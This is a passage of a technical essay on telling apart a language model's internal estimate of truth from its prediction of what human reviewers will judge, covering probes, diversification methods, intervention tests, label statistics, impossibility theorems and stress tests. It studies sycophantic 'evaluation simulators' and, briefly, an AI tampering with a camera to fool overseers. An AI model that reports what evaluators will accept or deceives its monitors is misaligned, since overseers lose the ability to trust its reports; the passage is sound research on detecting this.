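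Wang and colleagues looked for where this happens by applying the model's final readout to each intermediate layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, no answer is clearly ahead in the first ten. The correct answer pulls ahead in later layers if the prompt contains no opinion. When the user does give an opinion, the user's answer gains between layers 16 and 19 and then dominates, and the correct answer never takes a strong lead.

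Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge. The readings fit that description badly, because the model never showed a strong preference for the correct answer for the opinion to override. But they don't rule it out, because the method measures which answer the model favors, and the quirky models show that a probe may still read the truth when the model favors a different answer.

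The researchers also copied activations between runs with and without the opinion, which changed the answers in both directions. But they copied at layer 32, which feeds directly into the output, so the copied activations would be expected to bring their answer with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points to an earlier stage. It adds a "sycophancy direction" to the activations of three models (*steering*) and finds the widest usable range of steering strengths between layers 12 and 15, in models with 32 or 36 layers. One of them, Tülu 3 8B, builds on Llama 3.1, so a difference in model family does not easily explain the gap. However, the layers where steering works well may not be the ones where the tendency normally arises.

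The larger problem for the belief feature is that a sycophantic model only has to copy an opinion from the prompt. In the code example, the reviewers have not yet given an opinion, so the model has to predict it.

### Models that track somebody else's belief

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether people can make such predictions. In one story, somebody moves a key while its owner is out of the room, and the reader has to say where the owner will look. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that gave false-belief stories to two models with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes on *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. The probes could separately decode what the character believed and what was true. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, even on tasks other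 than the one used to train the probe. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) similarly finds many attention heads in a video model that carry the protagonist's belief.

These stories have the structure of the truth-first formula, because the owner's belief follows from where the key was and what she saw. But each story states where the key is, so the model doesn't need to discover anything that people overlook.

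*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes closer to beliefs about the world at large. Its probe for what people of an era believed is trained on pairs of false statements, one that they would have accepted and one that they would have rejected. Darwin's contemporaries, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The probe distinguishes the two kinds with 95.2% accuracy. The truth probe scores them at −1.10 and −0.97, far below the +0.41 it gives statements that were accepted then and are still true. The belief probe's output can therefore change a great deal while the truth probe's output hardly changes.

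The researchers could assemble those statements because they know more physics than the Victorians did. Nobody can yet do the same for the best-informed people of today. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, so an informed person could have given it too. The results show that models can separate that answer from a particular person's mistake, but a model with a single feature for "what informed people conclude", and no separate estimate of the truth, could have produced the same results. On a question that nobody can answer, the truth might be just as easy to read from the middle layers, or the model might have no estimate of it at all.

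### Why a search for independent features misses this pair

The mutual information between the two features depends on how often they agree, not on how they are arranged inside the model. DivDis looks for heads that share little mutual information, and a head for the animal and a head for the ground can share 0 bits. In the code example, the truth feature labels half of the snippets sound and the belief feature labels 55% sound. Multiplying the shares for each pair of answers gives how often that pair would occur if the features were independent.

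| Truth feature | Belief feature | Actual share | Share if independent | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.431 |
| flawed | flawed | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.450 |
| flawed | sound | 0.05 | 0.275 | −0.123 |
| sound | flawed | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |

Each contribution is the actual share times the base-2 logarithm of the actual share divided by the independent share. In the top row, for example, $0.50 \times \log_2(0.50/0.275) \approx 0.431$. The contributions add up to about 0.76 bits of mutual information. The maximum is 1 bit, which two identical features would reach if each classified half of the snippets as sound.

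New data can bring the figure for cows and grass down to zero, because a photographer can find cows on sand. For truth and human belief, a figure of zero would mean that reviewers pass flawed snippets as often as sound ones, and so have no skill. Selecting from the existing snippets doesn't avoid this problem. No snippet in the example is both sound and rejected, so the two features become independent only if a researcher removes every sound snippet or every rejected one, which leaves one feature with the same value for every remaining snippet. The experiment with Victorian beliefs makes this kind of selection by using only false statements. If reviewers also rejected some sound code, a researcher who knew which verdicts were wrong could put together a balanced set, but the reviewers would do no better than chance on it.

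A penalty on mutual information therefore pushes training away from this pair. Suppose one head has learned the truth feature. A second head that makes 50 mistakes, 25 on sound snippets and 25 on flawed ones, shares 0.71 bits with it, slightly less than the belief feature does. A head that misclassifies a quarter of the sound snippets and a quarter of the flawed ones shares only 0.19 bits. The penalty falls as the second head makes more mistakes, whether or not they resemble a reviewer's. The labeled data limit this effect because every head has to fit them, but a head can fit the labeled snippets and still misclassify unlabeled ones.

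Benoit and colleagues used a small artificial case to work out why the mix of unlabeled data matters so much. Points lie on a square. The correct label depends on whether a point is on the left or right, and a misleading cue depends on whether it is high or low. The two always agree in the training data, and a first classifier learns the misleading cue. A version of DivDis then trains a second classifier to be independent of the first. If the misleading cue is right on half of the unlabeled points, this second classifier is exactly the correct one, whereas D-BAT learns the exact opposite of the cue. If the cue is wrong on all of the unlabeled points, the DivDis classifier's boundary ends up halfway between the misleading boundary and the correct one.

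The DivDis objective worked in that case because the correct classifier disagreed with the first one on half of the unlabeled points. The truth feature disagrees with the belief feature on only 50 of 1,000 snippets. If the first head has learned the belief feature and the second disagrees with it on 500 snippets, the second must be wrong on at least 450, because the belief feature is right everywhere outside the 50. Full disagreement, which D-BAT rewards, would make the second head wrong on 950. Both methods could do better on unlabeled code so hard that reviewers misjudge it about half the time or more, but a researcher would have to find such code without an answer key.

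Burns's plan to list truth-like features by searching for uncorrelated ones has the same weakness. The correlation between the truth feature and the belief feature in the code example is

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.50 \times 0.55}{\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.50}\,\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}} \approx 0.90.$$

If the search finds the belief feature first and then requires any further feature to have a low correlation with it, the search excludes the truth feature. A looser limit on correlation would allow the truth feature, but also any inaccurate copy of the belief feature in the activations.

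Searching for a different *direction* in activation space is more promising, because two directions can be at right angles even when their readings are strongly correlated. For example, if one activation held the truth feature's answer and another held the belief feature's, the directions would be at right angles, but their readings would still correlate at 0.90. So the right angle between the Victorian-belief probe and the truth probe does not show that belief and truth vary independently. A search for different directions could still keep returning copies of the belief feature, because a model may store the same feature in several directions.

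### Better reviewers move the belief feature

Improving the reviewers is another way to deal with the 50 disputed snippets. Suppose an AI tool helps them find 40 of the 50 flaws they used to miss. If the belief feature predicts the judgments of reviewers who have the tool, only 10 snippets remain in dispute. The feature then passes 510 snippets, and the flawed share falls from one in 11 to one in 51. Mistaking this feature for the truth feature therefore does much less damage.

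However, the truth feature and the belief feature become harder to tell apart. Their mutual information rises from 0.76 to 0.93 bits, and it now takes about 300 random snippets, up from 60, to have a 95% chance of including one on which they differ. Reviewers also miss the remaining flaws even with help.

Better reviewers help the researcher choose between the features if the belief feature still predicts the old reviewers' verdicts. It then passes 40 snippets that the new verdicts reject, and a label on any one of them is evidence against it. This advantage may disappear if developers train the model on the new verdicts, because training would then favor predicting them. A model could also make separate predictions for reviewers with and without the tool. The researcher could then reject the prediction for unaided reviewers, but the prediction for aided reviewers would still fit every new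 label.

The arrangement affects how easily the belief feature adapts. In the truth-first arrangement, the model already has the right answer on the 40 snippets and only has to change its estimate of what reviewers can see from $v = 0$ to $v = 1$. Mentioning the new tool in the prompt might be enough. In the opinion-first arrangement, the model would have to revise its prediction of the reviewers' verdicts and also stop correcting mistakes they no longer make.

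The evidence on whether models adjust to who is judging is mixed and indirect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models shift their answers more towards sources that the prompt presents as trustworthy. When a user and an outside source back different wrong answers, the models choose the outside source's answer more often. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that a user's claim to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped. A claim about oneself may influence models less than a description of a source does. Neither experiment involves reviewers with AI tools or measures a belief feature, so they show only that some models respond to some signs of reliability.

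The disputed set also need not keep shrinking. A more capable model may detect kinds of flaws that reviewers miss even with the tool, which would add to the set. If the tool leads reviewers to accept bad code, a belief feature that tracks their judgments will also be wrong about that code.

### Changing one feature to see whether the other follows

The dependence between the features might also help tell them apart. If the model computes belief from truth, changing the truth feature should change the belief feature, but changing the belief feature should not affect the truth feature. Other dependencies between the two should produce different results.

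| Arrangement | After changing the truth feature | After changing the belief feature |
|---|---|---|
| Truth first | belief feature changes | truth feature stays the same |
| Opinion first | belief feature stays the same | truth feature changes |
| Shared evidence | belief feature stays the same | truth feature stays the same |

A researcher could run the model on two snippets that are identical except for one visible bug, copy the truth feature's value from the flawed run into the sound run, and then run the remaining layers. Truth first predicts that the belief feature will now read "flawed". If the bug is one that reviewers miss, the belief feature should still read "sound", because $v = 0$ and the value of $t$ makes no difference. The researcher would then copy the belief feature's value in the same way and check whether the truth feature changes.

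The test is attractive because no step needs a label from the disputed set, but it only shows which feature the model computes from the other. The researcher can conclude that the first feature is the truth feature only by assuming that the model computes truth first. If it computes opinion first, the first feature is the belief feature. The details of the result wouldn't distinguish these cases either, because in both the dependent feature should mostly follow the other where the two agree and stay unchanged on the flaws that reviewers miss. The test can therefore support an identification only if the researcher has other grounds for it.

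It also assumes that each probe measures a quantity the model later uses, and that the researcher can change one feature without changing the other, which is difficult because the two are strongly correlated. A truth probe trained on ordinary statements may partly measure belief, so a change along its direction would move both features and look like evidence that the model computes belief from truth. Conversely, if the model stores its truth estimate in several places, changing one copy may have no effect on the belief feature even though the model computes belief from truth.

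Suppose the truth feature appears at layer 12 and the belief feature at layer 20. A change at layer 20 cannot affect layer 12, so finding the truth feature unchanged at layer 12 would be no evidence that the two features are independent. The researcher has to read the truth feature after layer 20, and even there the reading may only be a value carried forward from layer 12.

Changing the model's estimate by training avoids some of these problems. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 70B by training it on artificial documents that treat them as true. Most of these facts remained distinguishable from real knowledge, but no linear probe could separate the most plausible ones from what the model already held true. But documents that treat a claim as true also suggest that people believe it, so the training may change both features directly. Documents that describe a fact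 as true but unknown to everybody would suit this test better. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns more generally that it is hard to tell whether an experimenter has changed what a model believes or only led it to play a role.

The closest existing experiment uses much simpler models. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences produced by two interacting automata. Each automaton has a hidden state, and its output becomes the other's input. The network receives only the outputs, and it predicts them best by estimating both hidden states. These estimates occupied separate parts of the activations. Replacing one of them with an estimate from a different sequence changed the predictions as expected, closing about 98% of the gap to the ideal result.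 The method failed for some of the pairs of automata tested.

This shows that a researcher can sometimes change one internal estimate selectively and watch the output follow. But the network estimates the state of each automaton, not what one automaton believes about the other. These two estimates are also easier to keep apart than truth and belief. If the automata started out uncorrelated, then once the network has seen the outputs, learning one hidden state would give it no further information about the other. It can therefore save space by storing the estimates separately, without losing information. If one estimate covers three possibilities and the other four, separate storage takes $3 + 4 - 2 = 5$ numbers, while a joint estimate takes $3 \times 4 - 1 = 11$. Truth and human judgement do not separate in this way, because a model that is unsure whether a snippet is flawed would usually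 change its prediction of the reviewers' verdict if it found out.

Ehrlich and colleagues did not test whether changing one estimate alters the other, and the survey describes how the false-belief experiment changed task performance, not a second feature. Researchers do not appear to have run the full test on a language model's truth feature and belief feature, although a little-known experiment may exist. The Victorian beliefs would be a practical place to start, because researchers can already build separate probes for truth and for what Victorians accepted.

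## What human labels say where the two features disagree

Human labels on disputed snippets fail to show which feature is which, even though each label matches exactly one of the two. Which one it matches depends on how well the model predicts the labeler, so a correct label can match the belief feature and a wrong label can match the truth feature. The usual objection, that human labels on disputed inputs are wrong or missing, is true of the 50 missed flaws in the code example but doesn't fully explain why labels fail.

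### Three sources of disagreement

In the code example so far, the truth feature is always right and the belief feature always predicts the reviewers' labels. Real features would sometimes be wrong, so the two can disagree about a snippet because the reviewers misjudged the code, because the truth feature did, or because the belief feature mispredicted the reviewers.

The reviewers may be wrong about the code. In a *missed flaw*, the model detects a real flaw and correctly predicts that the reviewers will miss it. The model may also be wrong about the code. In a *false alarm*, the truth feature marks a sound snippet as flawed. The supposed flaw is subtle, so the belief feature predicts that reviewers will pass the snippet, and they do. Finally, the model may be wrong about the reviewers. In an *unexpected catch*, the model detects a real flaw and the belief feature predicts that the reviewers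 will miss it, but they find it.

With yes/no answers, each of these errors reverses an answer, so two errors cancel out. For example, if reviewers miss a flaw that the model predicted they would catch, both features indicate that the snippet is flawed, so they agree. The features disagree only when there is one error or all three.

| Case | Code | Reviewers' label | Truth feature | Belief feature | Label matches |
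|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed flaw | flawed | sound | flawed | sound | belief |
| False alarm | sound | sound | flawed | sound | belief |
| Unexpected catch | flawed | flawed | flawed | sound | truth |
| All three errors | flawed | sound | sound | flawed | truth |

A researcher can see everything in this table except whether the code is flawed, so they can't distinguish a flaw the reviewers missed from a false alarm by the model. In both cases, the reviewers label the code "sound" and the truth feature indicates a flaw.

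False alarms also mean that perfect labelers would not solve the problem. If reviewers never make mistakes and the model predicts their judgments perfectly, every disputed snippet is a false alarm and every label matches the belief feature. Choosing the belief feature would be sensible for code that people judge better than the model does. But the researcher wants a feature for code that people judge worse, where the belief feature repeats their mistakes.

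### The share of labels that match the belief feature

Let $h(x)$ be the reviewers' label on snippet $x$. The important quantity is the share of disputed snippets on which this label matches the belief feature:

$$q = \Pr\big(h(x) = b(x) \mid t(x) \neq b(x)\big).$$

Let $q$ be the share of disputed snippets on which the model correctly predicted the reviewers' labels. If $q$ is above one half, most labels on disputed snippets match the belief feature, so a researcher who relies on the labels will choose that feature.

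In the original example, $q$ is 1, because the belief feature predicts the reviewers' verdict on all 50 missed flaws. Adding 10 unexpected catches brings the total to 1,010 snippets. The labels then match the belief feature on 50 of the 60 disputed snippets and the truth feature on the other 10, so $q = 50/60 \approx 0.83$.

A test on all the snippets gives the same ranking. The truth feature agrees with 960 of the 1,010 labels, or 95%, and the belief feature agrees with 1,000, or 99%. On undisputed snippets, both features match the label or both miss it, so only the disputed ones can separate their scores. If the disputed snippets make up a share $d$ of the total, the belief feature's lead is

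$$d\,q - d\,(1 - q) = d\,(2q - 1),$$

which here is $0.059 \times 0.67 \approx 0.04$. The lead is small because $d$ is small, but it has the wrong sign, and a larger test set would only measure it more precisely.

More labels make the wrong choice more certain. The next table shows how often each feature matches most of the labels when a researcher draws disputed snippets at random, with repeats allowed.

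| Labels | Most match truth | Tie | Most match belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | – | 83.3% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 11.6% | 86.8% |
| 16 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Lee and colleagues used 16 labels to choose between two heads. With that many labels, the truth feature matches most of them about once in 2,700 tries.

These figures depend on how well the model predicts people, and some evidence suggests that models do this badly. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study by Brant and colleagues in which ten language models underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national test with 1,031 questions. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models told to answer like weaker students still solved about as many problems as before. A model's predictions of people may therefore be too poor for the belief feature to match most labels.

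However, both results suggest that models overestimate how well people do, and this error produces no unexpected catches. It makes the belief feature read "flawed" on flaws that reviewers miss, so the two features agree and the snippet leaves the disputed set. Suppose the belief feature wrongly predicts that reviewers will catch 20 of the 50 missed flaws. The disputed set then contains 30 missed flaws and 10 unexpected catches, and $q$ falls only to 0.75. Most labels would match the truth feature only if the belief feature predicted fewer than 10 of the 50 misses. Both studies also measured models' answers about exam questions, and a model's internal predictions about people might be more accurate than its answers.

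If labels on disputed inputs nearly always match the belief feature, a researcher who has exactly two candidates and knows that $q$ is above one half could in principle keep the one that matches fewer labels. But a search of a model's activations will also find inaccurate features, which conflict with the labels too. A feature that misclassifies a quarter of the snippets at random conflicts with far more labels than the truth feature does, so a researcher who selected for conflict with the labels would choose the inaccurate feature first.

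### Annotators who pass mostly accurate summaries

Human labels are sometimes wrong in a predictable way, and researchers have measured this in summarization. Summarization benchmarks record whether people judged a machine-written summary faithful to its source document. Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this rule or accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported.

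The benchmarks contain only one human verdict for each summary, so five open language models judged every sentence separately. Each summary then received two scores from each model, the average of its sentence judgments and the lowest of them. The lowest score follows the strict rule, since one bad sentence brings it to zero. On two of the four benchmarks, the human verdicts correlated better with the average than with the lowest score for all five models. On the other two, they correlated better with the average for three of the five.

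Zhang and colleagues next looked at summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the benchmark. A person rechecked the flagged sentences in a sample of these summaries against the source documents and found that 61 of 78 were unsupported, so most of these disagreements seem to be flaws that the original labelers missed. The rest were either false alarms or unclear.

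The sample is small, and the original annotators may have been less careful than an expert who spends hours on each label. The study also did not measure internal features. But it shows the mechanism behind the 95% and 99% in the code example. Zhang and colleagues point out that an automatic checker that averages over sentences, as people seem to, can match human labels better than one that applies the strict rule. The problem may also be hard to see in overall figures. When the researchers simulated one benchmark with perfect sentence judgments and 60% of the labels following the lenient rule, the two correlations differed by only 0.03.

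### When reviewers abstain

Reviewers who cannot tell whether a snippet is sound may say so instead of passing it. A missing label does much less damage than a wrong one. If reviewers abstain on 30 of the 50 missed flaws, the labeled part of the disputed set contains 20 missed flaws and the 10 unexpected catches, so $q$ falls to two thirds. If they abstain on more than 40 of the 50, most of the remaining labels match the truth feature.

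Forced guesses would do less harm than confident mistakes. If reviewers labeled the 50 snippets by tossing a coin, about 25 labels would match each feature, and the unexpected catches would put the truth feature ahead. But reviewers who overlook a flaw usually have no reason to feel unsure, so they approve the code as confidently as they approve sound code.

Suppose reviewers abstain on every flaw they would otherwise miss, and there are no unexpected catches. Then no snippet on which the features disagree has a label, and both features match every existing label. This is ordinary underspecification, as when a dataset has no photographs of cows on sand, except that the people who could supply the missing labels are the ones who abstained.

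In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) begin with a plan of this kind, which trains a *reporter* only on questions that people can answer with great confidence. The reporter is an added part of a model that answers questions using the model's internal computations. They hope it will also answer harder questions honestly. But a reporter that predicts what a person would say scores just as well in training as an honest one, and they conclude that nobody can say which of the two the training will produce.

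### What the impossibility theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into two theorems about systems that learn from an evaluator's feedback. One covers evaluators who make mistakes during training, and the other covers evaluators who make mistakes only afterward.

The theorems model the training situation as a network of variables that influence one another. Let $Y$ be a fact, such as whether a snippet is sound, $E$ the evaluator's verdict, and $D$ the system's answer. The system gets a reward of 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. It is *robustly capable* on the training conditions if its answers get the highest possible expected reward in each of them.

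The first theorem is about *learnable* mistakes. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake when

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid \text{inputs}) \neq \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid \text{inputs}),$$

where the inputs are what the system observes, including the question. In words, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

Occasional mistakes by reviewers are not enough to meet this condition. In the code example, reviewers miss 50 of the 500 flawed snippets. If nothing about a snippet indicates whether they will miss its flaw, each flawed snippet has a 90% chance of being rejected. Answering "flawed" then scores 0.9 on average, compared with 0.1 for "sound", so the honest answer scores higher. Suppose instead that all 50 missed flaws are timing errors between two processes, which reviewers always overlook. A system that can recognize these errors scores 1 on those snippets by answering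 "sound" and 0 by answering honestly.

Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This is because the answer with the highest expected reward on an input with a learnable mistake is the evaluator's probable verdict, and a robustly capable agent gives that answer. An earlier theorem in the same work implies that such an agent's own best guess is the truth, so its answer is dishonest. Christiano and colleagues had claimed more loosely that any human mistake in the training data favors a system that copies people. Requiring mistakes to be learnable excludes random slips, which no system can predict well enough to copy.

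The theorem's proof determines the agent's answers only under the training conditions. A system that answered "sound" on timing flaws and honestly on everything else would earn the same reward in training but would not be an evaluation simulator outside it. A choice between only two features rules out such a mixture, but a flexible probe could learn one. The theorem also applies only to an agent that earns the highest possible reward. In the original example, the truth feature would earn 95% of that reward, and the theorem doesn't determine whether training would stop there or continue to the belief feature.

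Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator is always right during training but makes mistakes under some other conditions. It also assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could return any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may return an evaluation simulator.

For the proof, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals: giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. When feedback is flawless, the same answers are optimal for both goals throughout training. An agent that pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere therefore counts as robustly capable in training, and an indifferent strategy may return that agent. When the evaluator later makes a mistake, the agent will repeat it.

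The theorem shows only that the strategy may return an evaluation simulator. By the same reasoning, it may also return an honest agent, and the theorem assigns no probability to either outcome. The result depends mostly on the strategy's indifference among capable agents, because a strategy that could return any of them could return an undesirable one. The proof adds that the evaluation simulator is among the capable agents even when the feedback contains no errors.

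Friedl and colleagues make a broader claim in their abstract, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour may still favour some capable agents over others, for example because its learning algorithm finds simple solutions first. If the developers knew that this preference led to honesty, the strategy would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply. In practice, developers don't know whether their training favours honest agents, so the theorem still applies.

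Other assumptions limit how far the results carry over to language models. The developers and the agent must describe the world with the same variables, so a question about a flaw has to mean the same thing to both. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the system's answer affects nothing except its own reward, which would not hold if programmers rewrote their code in response. The feedback formula assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. Such an evaluator makes mistakes only when it observes too little, whereas code reviewers often see the whole snippet and reason badly about it. Mistakes from bad reasoning can be just as learnable as mistakes from missing information, so a more realistic evaluator would probably not improve the result.

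Training on correct answers for inputs that the evaluator usually gets wrong would remove the advantage of evaluation simulators in Theorem 5.1 and the tie in Theorem 5.2. The standard remedies for underspecification try to supply such answers, and each requires something different from the labelers.

### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test. In a *stratified* test, the researcher divides the test data into groups and compares accuracy across them. Dividing the snippets by whether the two features agree needs no labels, but measuring accuracy in the disputed group does. With human labels for the 60 disputed snippets, the truth feature would score 17% and the belief feature 83%, so the researcher would conclude that the truth feature breaks down on difficult code. This test relies on reviewers for correct verdicts on exactly the code they misjudge, so it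 fails outright whenever $q$ is above one half.

A *shifted* test uses data from a different source or systematically changes the existing data. Moving to a new programming language requires new labels, and reviewers may make more mistakes in that language than they did before. Changing the existing data can avoid relabeling, just as a blurred photograph of a cow keeps the label "cow". But any errors in the old labels remain, so if reviewers passed a flawed snippet, the changed version is also labeled sound.

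The most useful type of test here is the *contrastive* test, which compares a model's answers on matched versions of the same input. It needs no label for the input if the researcher knows how the change should affect the answer. For instance, renaming a function throughout a self-contained program doesn't normally introduce or remove a flaw. Suppose that reviewers overlook 12 of the 50 flaws because a function has a reassuring name such as "validated_input", but would notice them under a neutral name. After the renaming, the belief feature changes its answer on those 12 snippets and the truth feature does not, which is evidence against the belief feature.

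People still have to supply the rule that renaming preserves soundness, but they can check one general rule more reliably than hundreds of difficult snippets. The test cannot distinguish the two features on the other 38 flaws, because reviewers miss those flaws under any name and renaming changes neither feature's output. If these two features were the only candidates, the 12 snippets would be enough to identify the truth feature, which would also be right on the other 38. But a feature that predicts the verdict of reviewers who ignore names would also pass the test, and it would be wrong on all 38.

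### Labels where the features disagree most

DivDis selects for labeling the inputs on which its heads disagree most. Lee and colleagues give a bound on the number of labels this method needs. The bound depends only on the number of heads and on how far the best head is ahead of the second best, which the researcher can measure only against the labels. If the labels are wrong, the same reasoning guarantees that a modest number of them will identify the head that best predicts the labeler.

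The method then performs worse than labeling randomly chosen snippets. Sixteen snippets drawn from all 1,010 include no disputed snippet about 38% of the time, and in those cases the researcher at least learns that the labels have not settled the choice. Sixteen disputed snippets nearly always produce a clear majority for the belief feature. The method's efficiency is an advantage for cows and camels but makes it more misleading here, and the method fails if the researcher takes the labels at face value.

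The list of disagreements is still useful because it shows reviewers where to look again. A reviewer who spends a day on one suspicious snippet may find a flaw that went unnoticed in an hour's inspection. The 10 unexpected catches already match the truth feature, so reviewers would need to find only 21 of the 50 missed flaws to give that feature a majority, 31 labels to 29. Used this way, the method fails only if reviewers can't find enough of the flaws even when they know which snippets to search.

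As with the AI tool for reviewers, the belief feature must still predict the original verdicts, and the reviewers must not report a flaw just because someone asked them to find one. A false report on a sound snippet would make a false alarm look like evidence for the truth feature.

### Reweighting and balanced groups

Another common remedy is to give rare combinations more influence. If only a few photographs show cows on sand, a researcher can count each of them many times, or retrain on a set with equal numbers of every combination. A classifier that relies on the ground then gets a large part of the training data wrong. Both methods require the researcher to know the animal and the ground in each photograph.

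For code, the researcher would group snippets by the reviewers' label and the belief feature's answer.

| Reviewers' label | Belief feature | Snippets | Label matches truth feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | 550 | 500 |
| flawed | flawed | 450 | 450 |
| flawed | sound | 10 | 10 |

If each group counts equally, the truth feature's average agreement with the labels is 97% (from 91%, 100% and 100%), and the belief feature's is 67% (from 100%, 100% and 0%). Reweighting thus appears to have selected the truth feature despite the 50 wrong labels.

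But the researcher's choice of groups guarantees this result. The group of 10 contains exactly the labels that the belief feature fails to predict, so the belief feature must score zero on it. If the researcher groups the snippets by the truth feature's answer instead, the 50 missed flaws form a group on which the truth feature scores zero, and the averages become 67% for the truth feature and 99% for the belief feature. Reweighting penalizes whichever feature the researcher has named as the misleading cue, and the researcher does not yet know which feature is misleading.

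The remedy can work when somebody has noticed some of the errors. Suppose later crashes expose 15 of the missed flaws and the researcher corrects their labels. Together with the unexpected catches, 25 disputed labels now match the truth feature and 35 match the belief feature. If the researcher has good reason to trust those 25 more and gives each of them more than 1.4 times the weight of the others, the truth feature fits the weighted labels better than the belief feature does. The truth feature is also right about the 35 flaws that nobody has noticed. Reweighting therefore requires some correct labels on disputed inputs, from either corrections or unexpected catches, and a way to recognize them, but people don't have to find every mistake.

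### Flaws that people plant

Researchers can also create difficult examples whose answers they know. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge from a camera whether the diamond is safe, so the system might learn to tamper with the camera. To label such cases, one person operates the vault and tries to fool the others. The operator then labels the result, knowing what happened.

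In the code example, a programmer could plant flaws in sound snippets and record them. If reviewers miss a planted flaw and the belief feature predicts the miss, the record supplies a correct label on an input where the two features disagree. The programmer needs 41 such flaws to outnumber the mistaken labels. Together with the 10 unexpected catches, they make 51 labels that match the truth feature, against 50 that match the belief feature. This is much easier than judging somebody else's code correctly, since the programmer only has to remember the change and be right that it causes a fault.

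Planted flaws can therefore rule out a feature that predicts ordinary reviewers, but Christiano and colleagues object that they don't rule out one that predicts better reviewers. In their example, people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers three and exploits one of them, while an observer considers three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100 would detect the attack and match the operator's label, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

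The same problem arises with code. Suppose 35 of the 50 missed flaws are of known kinds and 15 are of undiscovered kinds. A *thorough-reviewer* feature, which predicts the verdict of somebody who checks for every known kind of flaw, would be right on the 35 and wrong on the 15. It would also be right on every planted flaw, since programmers can plant only the kinds they know. Even thousands of planted flaws would therefore not be evidence for the truth feature over the thorough-reviewer feature. The two features disagree only on the 15 flaws of undiscovered kinds, where the reviewers' labels match the thorough-reviewer feature.

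Christiano and colleagues then let AI assistants help the operator discover new weaknesses, and assume that the assistants are honest. This enlarges the set of flaws that people can plant, so a reporter that simulates unaided people no longer matches every label. It does not cover weaknesses that a model has learned to exploit but that people could not discover with the available assistance. Such weaknesses may exist because acquiring some knowledge by training a large network can take fewer resources than acquiring it through research that people can follow. For example, a network might predict how proteins fold long before anybody has the resources to train an assistant that explains why.

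This objection comes from a deliberately strict method in which Christiano and colleagues reject a plan as soon as they can describe a plausible way it could fail, without estimating how likely that failure is. They do not show that real models contain a thorough-reviewer feature or that training would find it before the truth feature. If a model has only an ordinary belief feature and a truth feature, planted flaws could be enough to tell them apart, and the truth feature would then also detect the 15 flaws of undiscovered kinds.

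## Combining labelers who make different mistakes

So far, one team of reviewers has supplied nearly all the labels, so a mistake that the whole team makes can't be detected from the labels alone. Labels from several sources might reveal such mistakes if the sources don't all make the same ones. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because they often have to judge a new test without knowing for certain who is ill.

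### Scoring a new test against an imperfect one

Researchers usually score a new test against a *reference standard*, which *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) defines as the best available method for finding out whether a patient has the disease. When the reference is wrong and the new test is right, they count the disagreement as the new test's mistake. For example, lymph nodes infected with tuberculosis contain few bacteria, so a laboratory culture can miss the disease. If Xpert, a newer genetic test, detects a case that the culture missed, the result counts as a false positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Xpert MTB/RIF Assay for Lymph Node Tuberculosis* therefore warns that scoring against culture understates Xpert's *specificity*, the share of people without the disease who test negative.

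This is a closer precedent for the truth feature than the cows and camels example, where the labels are correct. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, mention an even closer one, in which diagnosis by computer appears to make more errors than it does because researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. In the original code example, the reviewers' judgments are the reference and "flawed" is a positive result. The reviewers pass 550 snippets, but the truth feature clears only 500 of them, so its specificity appears to be 91% when it is really 100%. The belief feature clears all 550 and appears perfect.

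The belief feature looks better because it makes the same mistakes as the reviewers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an imperfect reference can raise or lower a test's apparent accuracy, depending on whether the two make errors on the same patients. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons between two new tests and found that the bias in the difference between their accuracies was strong only when one test's errors correlated closely with the reference's errors and the other test's did not. That condition holds here, with the reviewers as the reference, because only the belief feature shares their errors.

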